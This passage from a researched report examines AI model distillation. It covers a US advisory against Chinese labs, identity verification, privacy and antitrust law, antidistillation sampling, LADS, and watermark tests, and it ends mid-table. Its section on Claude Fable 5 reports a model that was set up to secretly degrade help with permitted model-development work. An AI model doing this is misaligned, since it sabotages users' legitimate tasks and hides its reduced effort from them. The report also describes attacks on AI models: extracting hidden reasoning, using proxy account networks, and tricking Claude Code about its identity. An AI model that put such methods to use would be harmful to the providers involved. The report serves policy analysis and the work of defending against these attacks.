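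The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a permissive licence. Anyone can download this model and train on its answers without an account, and the Frontier Model Forum counts distillation from such models as authorised. The agencies therefore seem to have listed every American model they believed Moonshot had used, whether or not the use broke any terms.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had explained in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments.

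Parts of the advisory may have innocent explanations. The agencies may have merged records from different periods or confused a model with its later versions. Companies also test competitors' products, and their programmers use them. The agencies describe MiniMax using Claude Code to write and analyse its own software, which may break Anthropic's terms but is not distillation. They add that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product. Many API customers legitimately tell a model to answer under their own brand, so this is weak evidence of distillation unless MiniMax trained on the results.

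None of these explanations accounts for coordinated false accounts and systematic requests for hidden reasoning. The agencies may have classified evidence of both, but outsiders cannot check it. The advisory also provides little independent support for the providers' claims. According to SecureWorld, it describes MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours and cites industry disclosures of huge proxy networks, both of which Anthropic had reported in February. Caixin Global (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had championed the investigation.

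The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. Showing that a company collected answers does not establish this, and Wes (2026), in *[GAME THEORY] The Model Was Not Breached. It Was Mined*, notes that the public evidence does not show how much of any company's final model came from them. The agencies also think China's government probably knew about the distillation. SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction in the advisory, and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes Beijing as tacitly encouraging the practice but not directing it.

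China's embassy in Washington called the accusations a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry", Lyngaas reports in *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called them unfounded and attributed China's progress to its own strength in science. Neither addressed specific allegations or the errors in the dates in the remarks Lyngaas quotes. CNN asked DeepSeek and Alibaba for comment but published no reply from them, and none of the six companies appears to have responded to the advisory publicly.

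A mistaken attribution could have serious consequences, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions and export restrictions against Chinese companies whose distillation amounts to theft of intellectual property. Ten days after the advisory, Martindale reported that China was threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its AI models.

### Passports and face scans

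A provider can also ask customers to prove who they are. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced identity checks that organisations must pass to use some of its most advanced models through the API. At first, one identity document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, as Singh reported in Business Standard. Under the current rules in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, an individual can verify only one account or organisation.

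OpenAI requires a physical, government-issued photo ID and may ask for a selfie. Businesses may have to provide registration documents, a tax number and a description of their business. Customers who fail keep their existing access, but nobody at OpenAI can manually override the result. In a forum post titled *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a solo developer complained of being locked out after the system failed to match a Chinese-language Taiwanese identity card to an account in English. A distiller with a supply of documents can try another one after a failed check.

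Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identity documents and live selfies in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. A company called Persona runs the checks and creates a template of the user's facial geometry. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that Persona holds the images, while Anthropic is the data controller and can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic promises not to train its models on the data but will disclose it in response to valid legal process. In an earlier version of the page, Anthropic promised that the data would stay between the user, Persona and itself. The current version replaces "Persona" with "our fraud prevention partners", which could include more recipients.

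The GDPR treats biometric data as sensitive when a company uses them to identify someone, so Article 9 applies to face templates. A provider would probably need explicit consent. Users can consent more freely if refusing means losing only an optional feature rather than the whole account. Offering another way to verify, such as a video call or a company's registration documents, would also make consent freer.

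### How resold accounts defeat the checks

An identity check establishes only who opened an account. A reseller can pay people in permitted countries to show their passports and then take over the accounts. A stolen API key makes even this unnecessary, because the victim has already passed any check. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for such keys and victims who received fraudulent cloud charges of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

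The checks still make large networks more expensive to build. If every account needed its own document, the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February disclosure would have required 24,000 people or convincing forgeries. A distiller with only 1,000 verified accounts would have had to send 16,000 exchanges through each to collect the same amount, instead of fewer than 700. Counting exchanges per account would then be much more useful, and the provider would have less need to analyse text.

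Didit's *The Hydra Account Problem* argues that a provider must find out who is behind such networks. Didit sells identity checks, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Its argument supports comparing identity documents across accounts, but does not show that every customer should provide one.

### One check or continuous monitoring

An identity check takes a few minutes and doesn't involve reading what a user writes, whereas monitoring can cover every prompt for years. But the check has lasting effects because it links the user's legal name to everything they later ask, including questions they would have asked only under a pseudonym. If the documents leak, the user can get a new passport, but they can't change the face shown in it.

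An identity check is also less useful for detecting distillation, because a laboratory can register honestly and then break the terms, and knowing who a customer is does not show what they do with the answers. Verification works better for enforcing regional restrictions and preventing one person from opening hundreds of accounts.

The intrusion of an identity check is easiest to justify if the provider limits it to customers who request high volumes or particularly valuable features. A person who asks for a few recipes poses little risk of large-scale distillation. A provider could also promise verified customers less monitoring, so that the check replaces some surveillance instead of adding to it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers this on its verification page.

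Some restrictions do not require identifying users. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), API accounts opened after 31 August 2026 cannot edit Claude's earlier context when they use certain new models. This prevents distillers from repeatedly altering a conversation to extract hidden reasoning. The restriction applies to every new account, so Anthropic does not first have to decide who is suspicious, but some honest developers must change their software.

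Anthropic also uses a two-stage classifier that blocks requests for hidden reasoning, with a reported false positive rate below 0.1%. At that rate, it would wrongly block fewer than 1,000 of every million legitimate requests. Anthropic has charged for blocked requests since 24 September, so users also pay for requests blocked by mistake. The classifier has to process text but, like Google's protection for Gemini's reasoning traces, does not need the user's name.

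Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the company's new methods reduced the data distillers collected by about 90% to 99%. The figure can only include distillers Anthropic recognises, so it may miss those who switched to ordinary-looking requests.

### What American law lets a provider read and disclose

Two federal statutes govern the privacy of electronic communications. The Wiretap Act restricts intercepting messages in transit, and the Stored Communications Act restricts accessing or disclosing stored messages.

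The Wiretap Act allows a party to a communication to intercept it, and a chatbot's provider can argue that it is a party because users are writing to the provider. The argument is weaker when prompts arrive through another company's product, such as the clinic's translation service. A second exception lets a communications provider intercept messages when necessary to run the service or protect the provider's "rights or property".

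Courts developed that exception in cases where phone companies monitored calls to catch people using electronic devices to avoid paying. In United States v. Auler (1976), a federal appeals court accepted such monitoring but warned that a company could not invade privacy more than necessary. AI providers could invoke the exception too, though most distillers pay for their answers. A court would have to decide whether a provider's interest in preventing imitation counts as property under the exception, and how much of innocent users' traffic the provider could search.

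The exception protects a provider acting for itself. In McClelland v. McGrath (1998), a federal court in Illinois would not extend it to calls that a phone company intercepted at the police's request. A general advisory is unlikely to make AI companies agents of the government, but an FBI request to watch a particular account might.

The Stored Communications Act generally lets a provider look at messages on its own servers. Where the Act applies, the provider may not disclose their contents without an exception, such as consent or the protection of its rights or property. The provider may give a customer's metadata to a private company, even a competitor, without an exception, but needs an exception or legal process to give it to the government.

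Courts have not settled how the Stored Communications Act applies to chatbots. The Act protects text sent to a remote computing service only if the provider is not authorized to access that text for purposes beyond storage and processing. Many AI providers reserve that authority in their terms, which may remove the protection. In that case, the providers' privacy promises and state laws may matter more to users.

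### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 overrides these restrictions to let companies share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with the government and each other. If companies follow its rules, the Act protects them from lawsuits and limits how regulators can use the information. According to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, the information is also exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and sharing it does not waive legal privileges.

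Whether distillation counts as a threat under the Act depends on how the distiller works. The Act defines a threat as an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its information. Using a stolen API key fits this definition, and a trick that exposes hidden reasoning may fit because it affects confidentiality. Collecting ordinary answers fits poorly, and the Act expressly excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. That exclusion would not directly cover a business API contract, but breaking such a contract is not obviously a security threat either.

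Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. For example, it could send a rival the address of a server that uses stolen keys, but not every conversation that passed through that server.

The Act is in force until 11 December 2026. It first expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since revived it for short periods. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) still gave the December expiry date on 23 November. DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want an extension until 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul will accept a long-term renewal only if it includes a provision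 on speech.

If the Act lapses again, companies could still share information where other laws permit it. The Act would still protect earlier exchanges but not new ones, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explained before the first extension. A provider's lawyers may then reasonably advise against sharing anything more revealing than a prompt template.

### Sharing with competitors

The 2015 Act also exempts qualifying exchanges from antitrust law, but it does not exempt price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts. Without the exemption, ordinary antitrust rules would apply, and the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission advised in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to break them.

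A shared blacklist is riskier. If Anthropic wrongly bans a start-up, and OpenAI and Google ban it because Anthropic did, the start-up loses three leading suppliers through one mistake. It could then argue that they jointly refused to deal with a potential competitor. Each provider is safer if it treats a shared indicator as a lead, examines its own evidence and decides independently.

In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, the White House promised to share information with AI companies and help them coordinate, according to ASIS International. The memorandum cannot change antitrust law, and in June Anthropic was still asking the government to clarify those rules. Other large technology companies worry that the campaign against distillation will go too far. Caixin Global reports that Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face published a letter in July urging policymakers not to confuse legitimate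 model development with unauthorised data collection.

### European limits on disclosure

American permission to share information does not satisfy the GDPR. When a provider sends personal data to a competitor, it needs a legal basis for the disclosure, and the recipient needs one for using the data. Legitimate interest might cover sharing the IP address of a server involved in payment fraud. Sending a competitor a customer's conversations would be much harder to justify, especially if they contain sensitive information. A transfer to the United States must also meet the GDPR's rules on sending data abroad.

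Replacing a card number with a hash, a code computed from it, does not necessarily solve the problem. Two providers that use the same method can compare codes without exchanging card numbers. But if the recipient already has a customer with that card, it can match the code to that person. Under the reasoning in EDPS v SRB, the code is then probably personal data for the recipient too.

The GDPR's recitals recognise a legitimate interest in reporting possible crimes to the authorities in individual cases. A stolen credit card would be a good reason for such a report, but a breach of terms alone would not. In the Meta case, the CJEU held that a private company could not collect data for law enforcement when this was unrelated to its business. A provider that sends the police evidence of an attack on its own service is in a stronger position than one that regularly passes on lists of unusual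 customers.

### What sharing could look like in practice

The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious place for American providers to exchange indicators. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Outsiders do not know how often the members exchange information about distillers, or how much of it concerns identifiable customers. According to SecureWorld, the agencies did not specify who should run the exchange they want or what legal protection its participants would need.

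Wes recommends sharing only high-confidence indicators under narrow legal and privacy controls, and warns against a "universal customer dossier". The most useful items need not include a name:

| Indicator | What another provider could find | Who else it could implicate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt template without personal details | The same campaign on its own service | Users of a popular tool with similar prompts |
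| Server address | Accounts that use the same server | A reseller's or company gateway's other users |
| Hashed card number | Accounts opened with the same card | The victim of a card theft |
| Name or identity document | Accounts opened by the same person | Someone whose identity a distiller borrowed or bought |

Sharing a prompt template reveals the least about individual users, but the company that receives it has to search its own users' prompts for matches. Companies can avoid that search by sharing server addresses or hashed card numbers instead, but these connect a person's accounts across companies.

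An indicator should also expire, since an IP address may soon belong to someone else. If the original provider finds that it accused an innocent customer, it needs to tell every recipient to delete the indicator and review any bans based on it, so it needs a record of who received each indicator. The customer should be able to appeal to the provider that made the accusation, because a competitor that received only a hashed card number may be unable to tell whether the accusation was wrong.

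## Altering outputs against distillers: antidistillation sampling

A provider can also change its model's answers to make them less useful to distillers as training data. It does not have to identify distillers if it makes the same change for every customer. If it changes only suspects' answers, honest customers who are wrongly suspected will get worse answers and may never find out.

### Hidden and summarised reasoning

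The simplest change is to withhold the reasoning trace. Anthropic never shows customers Claude's raw reasoning. Customers get a summary or, by default on many models, an empty field. Anthropic sends the full reasoning with the answer in encrypted form, which it describes as a measure against distillation. OpenAI and Google also return summaries.

Showing only a summary of the model's reasoning requires no monitoring, but it also disadvantages honest users. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, customers pay for all the reasoning, not just the summary. If Fable 5 writes 8,000 tokens of reasoning and returns a 500-token summary, the customer pays 40 cents for the reasoning at the launch price of $50 per million tokens, and cannot check the reasoning they paid for. Mistakes are also harder to trace. In the Hacker News thread *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output*, one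 user complained that they would have spotted an error immediately if they had seen the full reasoning, though another preferred summaries.

Showing summaries instead of full reasoning may not protect much against distillation. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) had a weak model expand the summaries and answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini into plausible full reasoning, then trained students on the result. After reinforcement learning, these students did about as well as students trained on the real traces. The students were small and the tests covered only mathematics, so a large laboratory's results could differ. But the explanation is general, because a proof detailed enough for a mathematician to follow is also detailed enough to train on, and removing steps to hinder distillers also makes the proof harder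 for users to follow.

Summaries have a separate privacy benefit. Javaheri's group cites evidence that they keep a model from revealing passwords and API keys it has memorised.

### Poisoning the reasoning

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, leave the reasoning visible but try to make it harmful to train on. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token x in its vocabulary a probability p(x), and the software draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. Antidistillation sampling changes the draw:

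new probability of x ∝ exp(log p(x) / τ + λΔ(x))

The temperature τ controls how varied the text is. Δ(x) estimates how much worse a student would become at a chosen task, such as mathematics, by training on x. The provider sets λ, the weight given to this estimate. With τ = 1 and λ = 0, the formula gives the original probabilities.

Suppose τ is 1 and the teacher assigns "so" a probability of 60% and "but" 40%. If λΔ is 0 for "so" and 1 for "but", their weights become 0.6 and 0.4 × e, or about 1.09, and the probability of "but" rises to 64%. The same λΔ of 1 would raise a token's probability from 0.1% to only about 0.3%, so a word that makes no sense in the sentence usually stays unlikely.

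The provider cannot know which student a distiller will train, so it estimates Δ with a small model of its own, the proxy student. In principle, it could train the proxy on each possible token in turn and measure how much its error ℓ on the task changed. That would take tens of thousands of training steps for every token of the answer. Savani and colleagues instead compute g = ∇ℓ(θ) once. This gradient is the direction in which the proxy's weights θ would have to move for its error to grow fastest. They keep a second copy of the proxy, moved a tiny distance ε in that direction, and compare the two:

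Δ(x) ≈ [log p(x; θ + εg) − log p(x; θ)] / ε

A token therefore gets a bonus if the slightly damaged copy gives it a higher probability than the original proxy does. For small steps, the bonus is proportional to the result of the slow method, because both depend on the inner product of g and the gradient of log p(x). The provider only has to run two small models alongside the teacher.

Savani's group tested the method on mathematics problems, with a 7-billion-parameter teacher derived from DeepSeek-R1, a Qwen model as the proxy and a Llama model as the student. They compared it with raising the temperature, which also spoils the traces by making the text more random. Pushing the student below its accuracy before distillation required a temperature so high that the teacher solved only 20% of the problems. Antidistillation sampling had the same effect on the student while the teacher still solved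 70%. The method worked even though the proxy and the student came from different families, which is encouraging for a provider that has to guess which model a distiller is training.

A teacher model that gets three problems in ten wrong is still a poor product. A provider can choose a smaller λ, but this gives less protection against distillation. Accuracy also doesn't capture all of the harm to users, who read the steps as well as the final answer. Someone learning algebra gains little from a correct answer if the derivation is confusing. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that tests should also cover the fluency and usability of the reasoning.

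Later methods alter the text differently. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that training on rewritten traces reduced a student's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test, to about 10%, near random guessing. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) changes only a few influential parts of a trace and accounts for whether the distiller could notice. But a distiller is more likely to notice than an honest user, because the companies accused by the NSA, CISA and FBI check answers for tampering, while honest users such as nurses or accountants do not.

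### After further training

A distiller can also repair much of the damage. Javaheri and colleagues trained small students on teacher outputs poisoned at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% relative to normal. Immediately after distillation, all three students were worse than an unpoisoned one. The students then received reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Those from the two milder settings almost caught up, and did better than a model that had received reinforcement learning without any distillation. Only the strongest poison had a lasting effect, and at that setting the teacher's answers were nearly useless to everyone.

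Javaheri's group thinks even a 10% loss would be too much for a commercial model. Their experiment used one very small student model, so it does not prove that the effects of poisoning never last. But reinforcement learning is a normal part of building a reasoning model, and a defence that fails after it would do little against a serious laboratory. The group sees more promise in examining related requests together, which again requires the provider to monitor requests.

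### Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling

In May 2026, Diao and colleagues proposed Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling (LADS), a defence against distillers with many accounts. It changes only the random numbers that the software uses to draw tokens, and it doesn't make any individual answer worse.

LADS sorts prompts into groups by meaning and counts how many prompts each account has sent in each group. The group and the count determine the seed, the starting value for the random numbers. Every account therefore gets the same seed for its first question about a subject, the same second seed for its second question, and so on. A secret key keeps users from predicting the random numbers.

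Suppose one person owns 50 accounts, and each account asks for the first time how to prove that the square root of 2 is irrational. Ordinarily, the owner would collect 50 different answers, but under LADS every account gets the same one. A customer who asks 50 times from one account still gets 50 independent answers.

"Lossless" means that, for each account, every answer has the same probability as it would without the defence, and the answers are independent of each other. A customer with one account could not detect LADS by examining the answers.

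LADS harms the student by reducing the number of independent examples it learns from. The gap between a student's error on its training data and its error on new data typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of independent examples. A distiller with K accounts and T exchanges on each normally has n = KT. In the simplest version of LADS, where the model generates samples without a prompt, every account receives the same T samples, so n falls to T and the gap is √K times as large, or about seven times with 50 accounts. When prompts differ, n is roughly NT, where N is the number of groups that the distiller's task covers. The theory therefore predicts serious harm only if N is much smaller than K.

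The results for language models, with a large Qwen model as the teacher, were moderate:

| Test | Student | Before distillation | After ordinary sampling | After LADS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| MATH (harder problems) | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
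| HumanEval (programming) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

LADS removed between 19% and 44% of what the students gained, so every student still improved considerably.

The experimental setup also favoured the defence. The teacher answered each problem in ten different wordings, and for mathematics there was about one group per problem, so the ten answers often shared a seed. A distiller who asked ten different problems instead would probably lose less. The researchers also switched off the teacher's reasoning mode and did not train the students with reinforcement learning after distillation.

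LADS also needs accurate grouping. Diao and colleagues tested it on an image model with 50 accounts and measured the statistical distance between the student's images and real ones, where a larger distance means worse images. The distance rose from 8.5 to 29.8 when the accounts shared all their random noise and every prompt went to the right group, but only to 9.2 when they shared 70% of the noise and about 70% of prompts went to the right group.

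Prompts from real campaigns may fall into too many groups for the defence to work well. The mathematics tests alone used 7,500 groups each. With groups that narrow, the prompts in a campaign covering coding, agents and customer service could easily fall into more groups than the Alibaba campaign had accounts, and the theory would then predict little harm. Diao's team also concedes that a distiller who worked out the grouping could send similar prompts through the same account.

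The defence is lossless only for one account at a time. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that academics who run large evaluations from many accounts would get less varied answers, and recommend that providers offer these academics separate access. Unconnected users could notice the effect too. If thirty pupils each asked for their first essay plan on *Hamlet*, they could receive nearly identical plans and appear to have copied from each other.

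LADS creates data about every user, even though it labels no one a suspect. The provider has to classify each prompt by subject and keep a count of each account's prompts on each subject, though it doesn't have to keep the prompts themselves. A count of twelve prompts about infertility treatment would reveal something sensitive about a person. The provider could delete the counts every month if it replaced the secret key at the same time. If it deleted only the counts, each account would start again with its old seeds, and customers who repeated a question could get the same answer as before.

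### Honest users who receive worse answers

If a provider poisons answers only for suspected distillers, most customers are unaffected, but those it wrongly suspects get the same poisoned answers as real distillers. For example, if a service has 200,000 customers, 100 of them distillers, and its detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, it will flag 90 distillers and about 1,000 honest customers.

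The model normally answers 90% of questions correctly. For flagged customers, the provider uses poison as mild as the weakest in Javaheri's test, which lowers accuracy by a tenth, to 81%. If each customer asks 40 questions a month, the 1,000 flagged honest customers together receive about 3,600 extra wrong answers a month. At the false positive rate of 11.6% that Khilar measured on real conversations, the figure would be about 83,000. Poisoning everybody's answers would need no detector but would cause about 720,000 extra wrong answers.

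Targeting therefore reduces the total harm. But if the provider keeps the change secret, wrongly flagged customers won't know to contact customer support, as they would if they were blocked. When they get a subtly wrong answer, they may blame the model or rely on the answer, so the provider loses one of the best ways to discover its own mistakes.

Providers can also restrict a dangerous subject for nearly everyone, without judging whether a particular user is a distiller. Javaheri and colleagues point to Fable 5's block on cybersecurity requests, which reportedly stopped a rival from using the model to improve its own model's hacking ability. Honest security researchers lose the same help, but they know it and can look elsewhere.

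### Decoy tools in Claude Code

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the readable source code of Claude Code. A programmer who blogs as alex000kim found an option in it called "anti-distillation". When it was on, the program sent a request for Anthropic's server to add descriptions of nonexistent tools to the model's instructions as decoys. A distiller who recorded the traffic would have false material in their training data.

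Anthropic controlled the option through a remote switch, so the leak proves that it had built the decoys, but not how many users received them or whether they worked. An honest user might never notice the decoys, unless the model wasted time trying to use a tool that didn't exist. No published figures support either possibility.

The code could also replace the model's comments between tool calls with summaries, but only for Anthropic's staff. Alex000kim thought anyone serious about distillation could get around these measures after reading the code, and that the real protection was "probably legal, not technical". Like the hidden marker in the same program, the defence relied partly on a secret that Anthropic had placed on customers' computers.

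### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic went further with Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. In the model's system card, a safety document, Anthropic disclosed that it would secretly limit the model's help with frontier model development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. The programmer Willison (2026) quoted the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. To do this, Anthropic could change the user's prompt, shift the model's internal activations or use a small trained addition to its weights. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

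The policy covered model development whether or not the user was collecting answers to train on. The original system card listed distillation among the areas where safeguards would be visible. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that requests flagged as distillation would go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that users would be told. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) adds that the API instead blocks flagged requests by default and gives a reason. The secret limits and the distillation safeguards shared a justification, since Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to develop competing models.

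Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Nathan Lambert calling the hidden restriction "appalling" and the policy analyst Dean Ball calling it "secret sabotage". Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that researchers also worried that they had paid for a model that did not do what they expected.

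Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible. Willison (2026) reproduced its explanation in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it to find its limits. It said it could aim an invisible one more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives. The company warned Fortune that users might now see more false positives.

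This is an advantage of secrecy, but Anthropic did not publish the error rate of either version. A visible mistake is also easier to deal with. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's safeguards, taken together, made it fall back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in one independent evaluation. Evaluators could see this and decide whether to count those tasks. If Fable had secretly given weaker answers, the evaluators would have unknowingly published a misleading score.

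### Is covert degradation lawful?

No court is known to have ruled on a provider that secretly worsened a model's answers, but consumer law offers some close comparisons. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers, including by leaving out important information. In 2014 it sued AT&T for slowing down customers with "unlimited" data plans without adequately telling them, and AT&T paid $60 million to settle in 2019. EU law also prohibits companies from withholding information that an average consumer needs to make an informed purchase. Apple agreed to a €25 million fine in France in 2020 because it had not told iPhone users that updates could slow down phones with old batteries. Apple had a defensible reason for the slowdown, to prevent sudden shutdowns, but it still should have told users.

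Secretly poisoning answers seems harder to defend than slowing phones. People notice when a phone is slow, but they may not notice that an answer about a drug dose or a tax deadline is wrong before they act on it. A provider would have a better defense if it only shortened answers or withheld the model's reasoning, and had told customers in advance that it might.

Distillers have little basis for a contract claim, since they broke the terms first. A customer flagged by mistake could argue that the provider sold one model and delivered a worse one. The provider would point to its terms, which usually promise no particular accuracy. Courts might accept that defense for ordinary model errors, but it is weaker for errors the provider caused on purpose. EU consumers have additional protection, because a digital service must perform as they can reasonably expect unless they expressly and separately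 accepted a specific shortcoming when they signed up. Business customers depend much more on their contracts.

The GDPR applies when the provider bases the change on a flag attached to a person's account. The provider then needs a legal basis and must give notice, and the person has a right to see the data the company holds about them and to have mistakes corrected. A flag that determines how well the model answers would normally be part of that data. The provider could invoke trade secrecy, but after Dun & Bradstreet Austria it could not expect to decide alone whether that claim is valid. If the worse answers affect someone significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, they cannot use a right to contest the decision unless they know it was made.

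The American agencies' advice to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers does not exempt providers from any of these laws. A provider could cite it as evidence of a serious purpose, which might help when the FTC weighs a practice's benefits against the harm to consumers. But the benefits have to be real, and Javaheri's results suggest that mild poisoning may have no lasting benefit.

A provider could instead tell each customer when it restricts their answers, much as Fable 5's distillation safeguard does. This would also tell a distiller that the provider has detected the campaign, and the distiller could move to another account. Secrecy would delay this only until the distiller's own tests detected the change, while an honest customer might rely on the altered answers for much longer.

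## Testing the suspected copy: watermarks and model comparison

A provider can also test the model it suspects of being a copy, which does not require reading its own users' prompts. The provider needs an account with the competitor, or the competitor's weights if they are public. The results are most convincing if the provider watermarked its model's text in advance.

### A secret preference for some words

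A text watermark is a statistical pattern that readers do not notice but anyone with a secret key can test for. In a scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, software combines the key with the last few tokens and uses the result to pick a "green" set, for example a random half of the vocabulary. It then raises the probability of every green token. The set changes whenever the preceding tokens change, so the text shows no obvious favourite words.

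Someone with the key can work out the green set at each position and count the green tokens. Suppose a text has T tokens, of which g are green, and γ is the share of the vocabulary in each green set. Unmarked text should contain about γT green tokens. The test measures the excess in standard deviations:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

If T = 10,000, γ = 0.5 and g = 5,200, the expected count is 5,000, the standard deviation is 50, and z = 4. Chance alone would produce a result at least this high about once in 32,000 tests (p = 0.00003). An excess of two tokens in a hundred is strong evidence in a text of this length, though it would be too small to detect in a single paragraph.

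The formula assumes that each token of an unmarked text has an independent chance γ of being green. Repetition breaks this assumption, because a phrase that is green by luck will be green every time the model repeats it. If every sequence in the example occurred four times, there would be only 2,500 independent observations and z would be 2. Unmarked text would exceed that value by chance in about one in 44 tests.

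Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, found that a watermark test can give a false positive when the test prompts are watermarked and the model repeats phrases from them. A model that had never been trained on watermarked text got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰, even when they counted each sequence only once. Excluding the repeated phrases raised the average to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for such a model.

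### Radioactivity

Sander's group tested whether a student trained on watermarked text picks up the pattern, an effect they call radioactivity. The student learns only that certain tokens are more common after certain others, not the key that produces the pattern. Without the key, the green set (the tokens the watermark favors) after one phrase can't be predicted from the green set after another, so the provider has to test phrases that the student probably saw in training.

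In the main experiment, Llama-2-chat wrote 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, and the researchers trained the older Llama-1 on mixtures of watermarked and unmarked pairs. When they had Llama-1's weights, they ran watermarked text through it and scored 225,000 of its predictions. When they had only its outputs, they scored 600,000 tokens of its answers, which took roughly 10,000 queries.

| Access to the student | Provider kept the exchanges used in training | Provider kept no such exchanges |
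|---|---|---|
| Weights | p < 10⁻³⁰ with 1% of the training data watermarked | p < 10⁻⁵ with 5%, p < 10⁻¹⁰ with 10% |
| Outputs only | p < 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% | p < 10⁻⁵ with 10% |

Another of the group's results suggests that the middle column doesn't justify keeping every customer's conversations. With 5% of the training data watermarked and access to the weights, the p-value was about 10⁻⁶ when the student's training exchanges made up 0.1% of the provider's records, which is hardly better than having no records. It was 10⁻¹⁶ when they made up 5% of the records, and below 10⁻³⁰ at 10%. A distiller's exchanges would be a tiny part of a complete archive, so storing everyone's conversations would strengthen the test very little. Keeping only the exchanges of a few accounts already under suspicion would strengthen it much more, and is easier to justify under the GDPR.

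### Milder marks and a newer test

Raising the probability of green tokens changes what the model writes. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark that distorts the output less. The key gives each token a random-looking number R between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the largest R^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that token. Averaged over all keys, each token still appears with probability p, but the chosen tokens tend to have high values of R, which a detector can add up. When the model is almost certain of the next token, R has little effect on the choice, so predictable text such as a line of code carries little of the mark.

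Gentler watermarks are harder to detect in a student model. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) trained 1,200 students with 24 architectures on mathematical reasoning watermarked with TextSeal. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the 2024 test for outputs detected 29% of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 1.3% when it depended on three. A new test by Chang's group detected 79% and 45%, respectively.

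The new test does not count tokens. It takes the student's answers and computes how training on them would change the weights of a small separate model. It does the same for fresh teacher text marked with the real key, and for text marked with 999 decoy keys that the provider has never used for customers. After removing the changes that unmarked models' answers also cause, it ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely their effect matches the student's:

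p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the real key) / 1,000

If the student's answers contain no trace of the real key, every rank is equally likely, so the p-value is valid even if the tokens are not independent.

A false positive rate of 0.1% is also much more useful here than in traffic monitoring, because the provider has far less to test. If it checked 200 competing models, it would expect only 0.2 false accusations.

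Watermark detection is vulnerable to the steps distillers normally take next. The table shows the share of student models detected at a 1% false positive rate, using a watermark that depends on one preceding token.

| Condition | New test | 2024 test |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 100% | 43% |
| Reinforcement learning on school mathematics | 100% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning on unmarked multilingual mathematics | 16% | 34% |
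| Fine-tuning on unmarked general reasoning | 1% | 15% |
| Test prompts about code instead of mathematics | 5% | 19% |
| Test prompts from ordinary chat | 1% | 4% |

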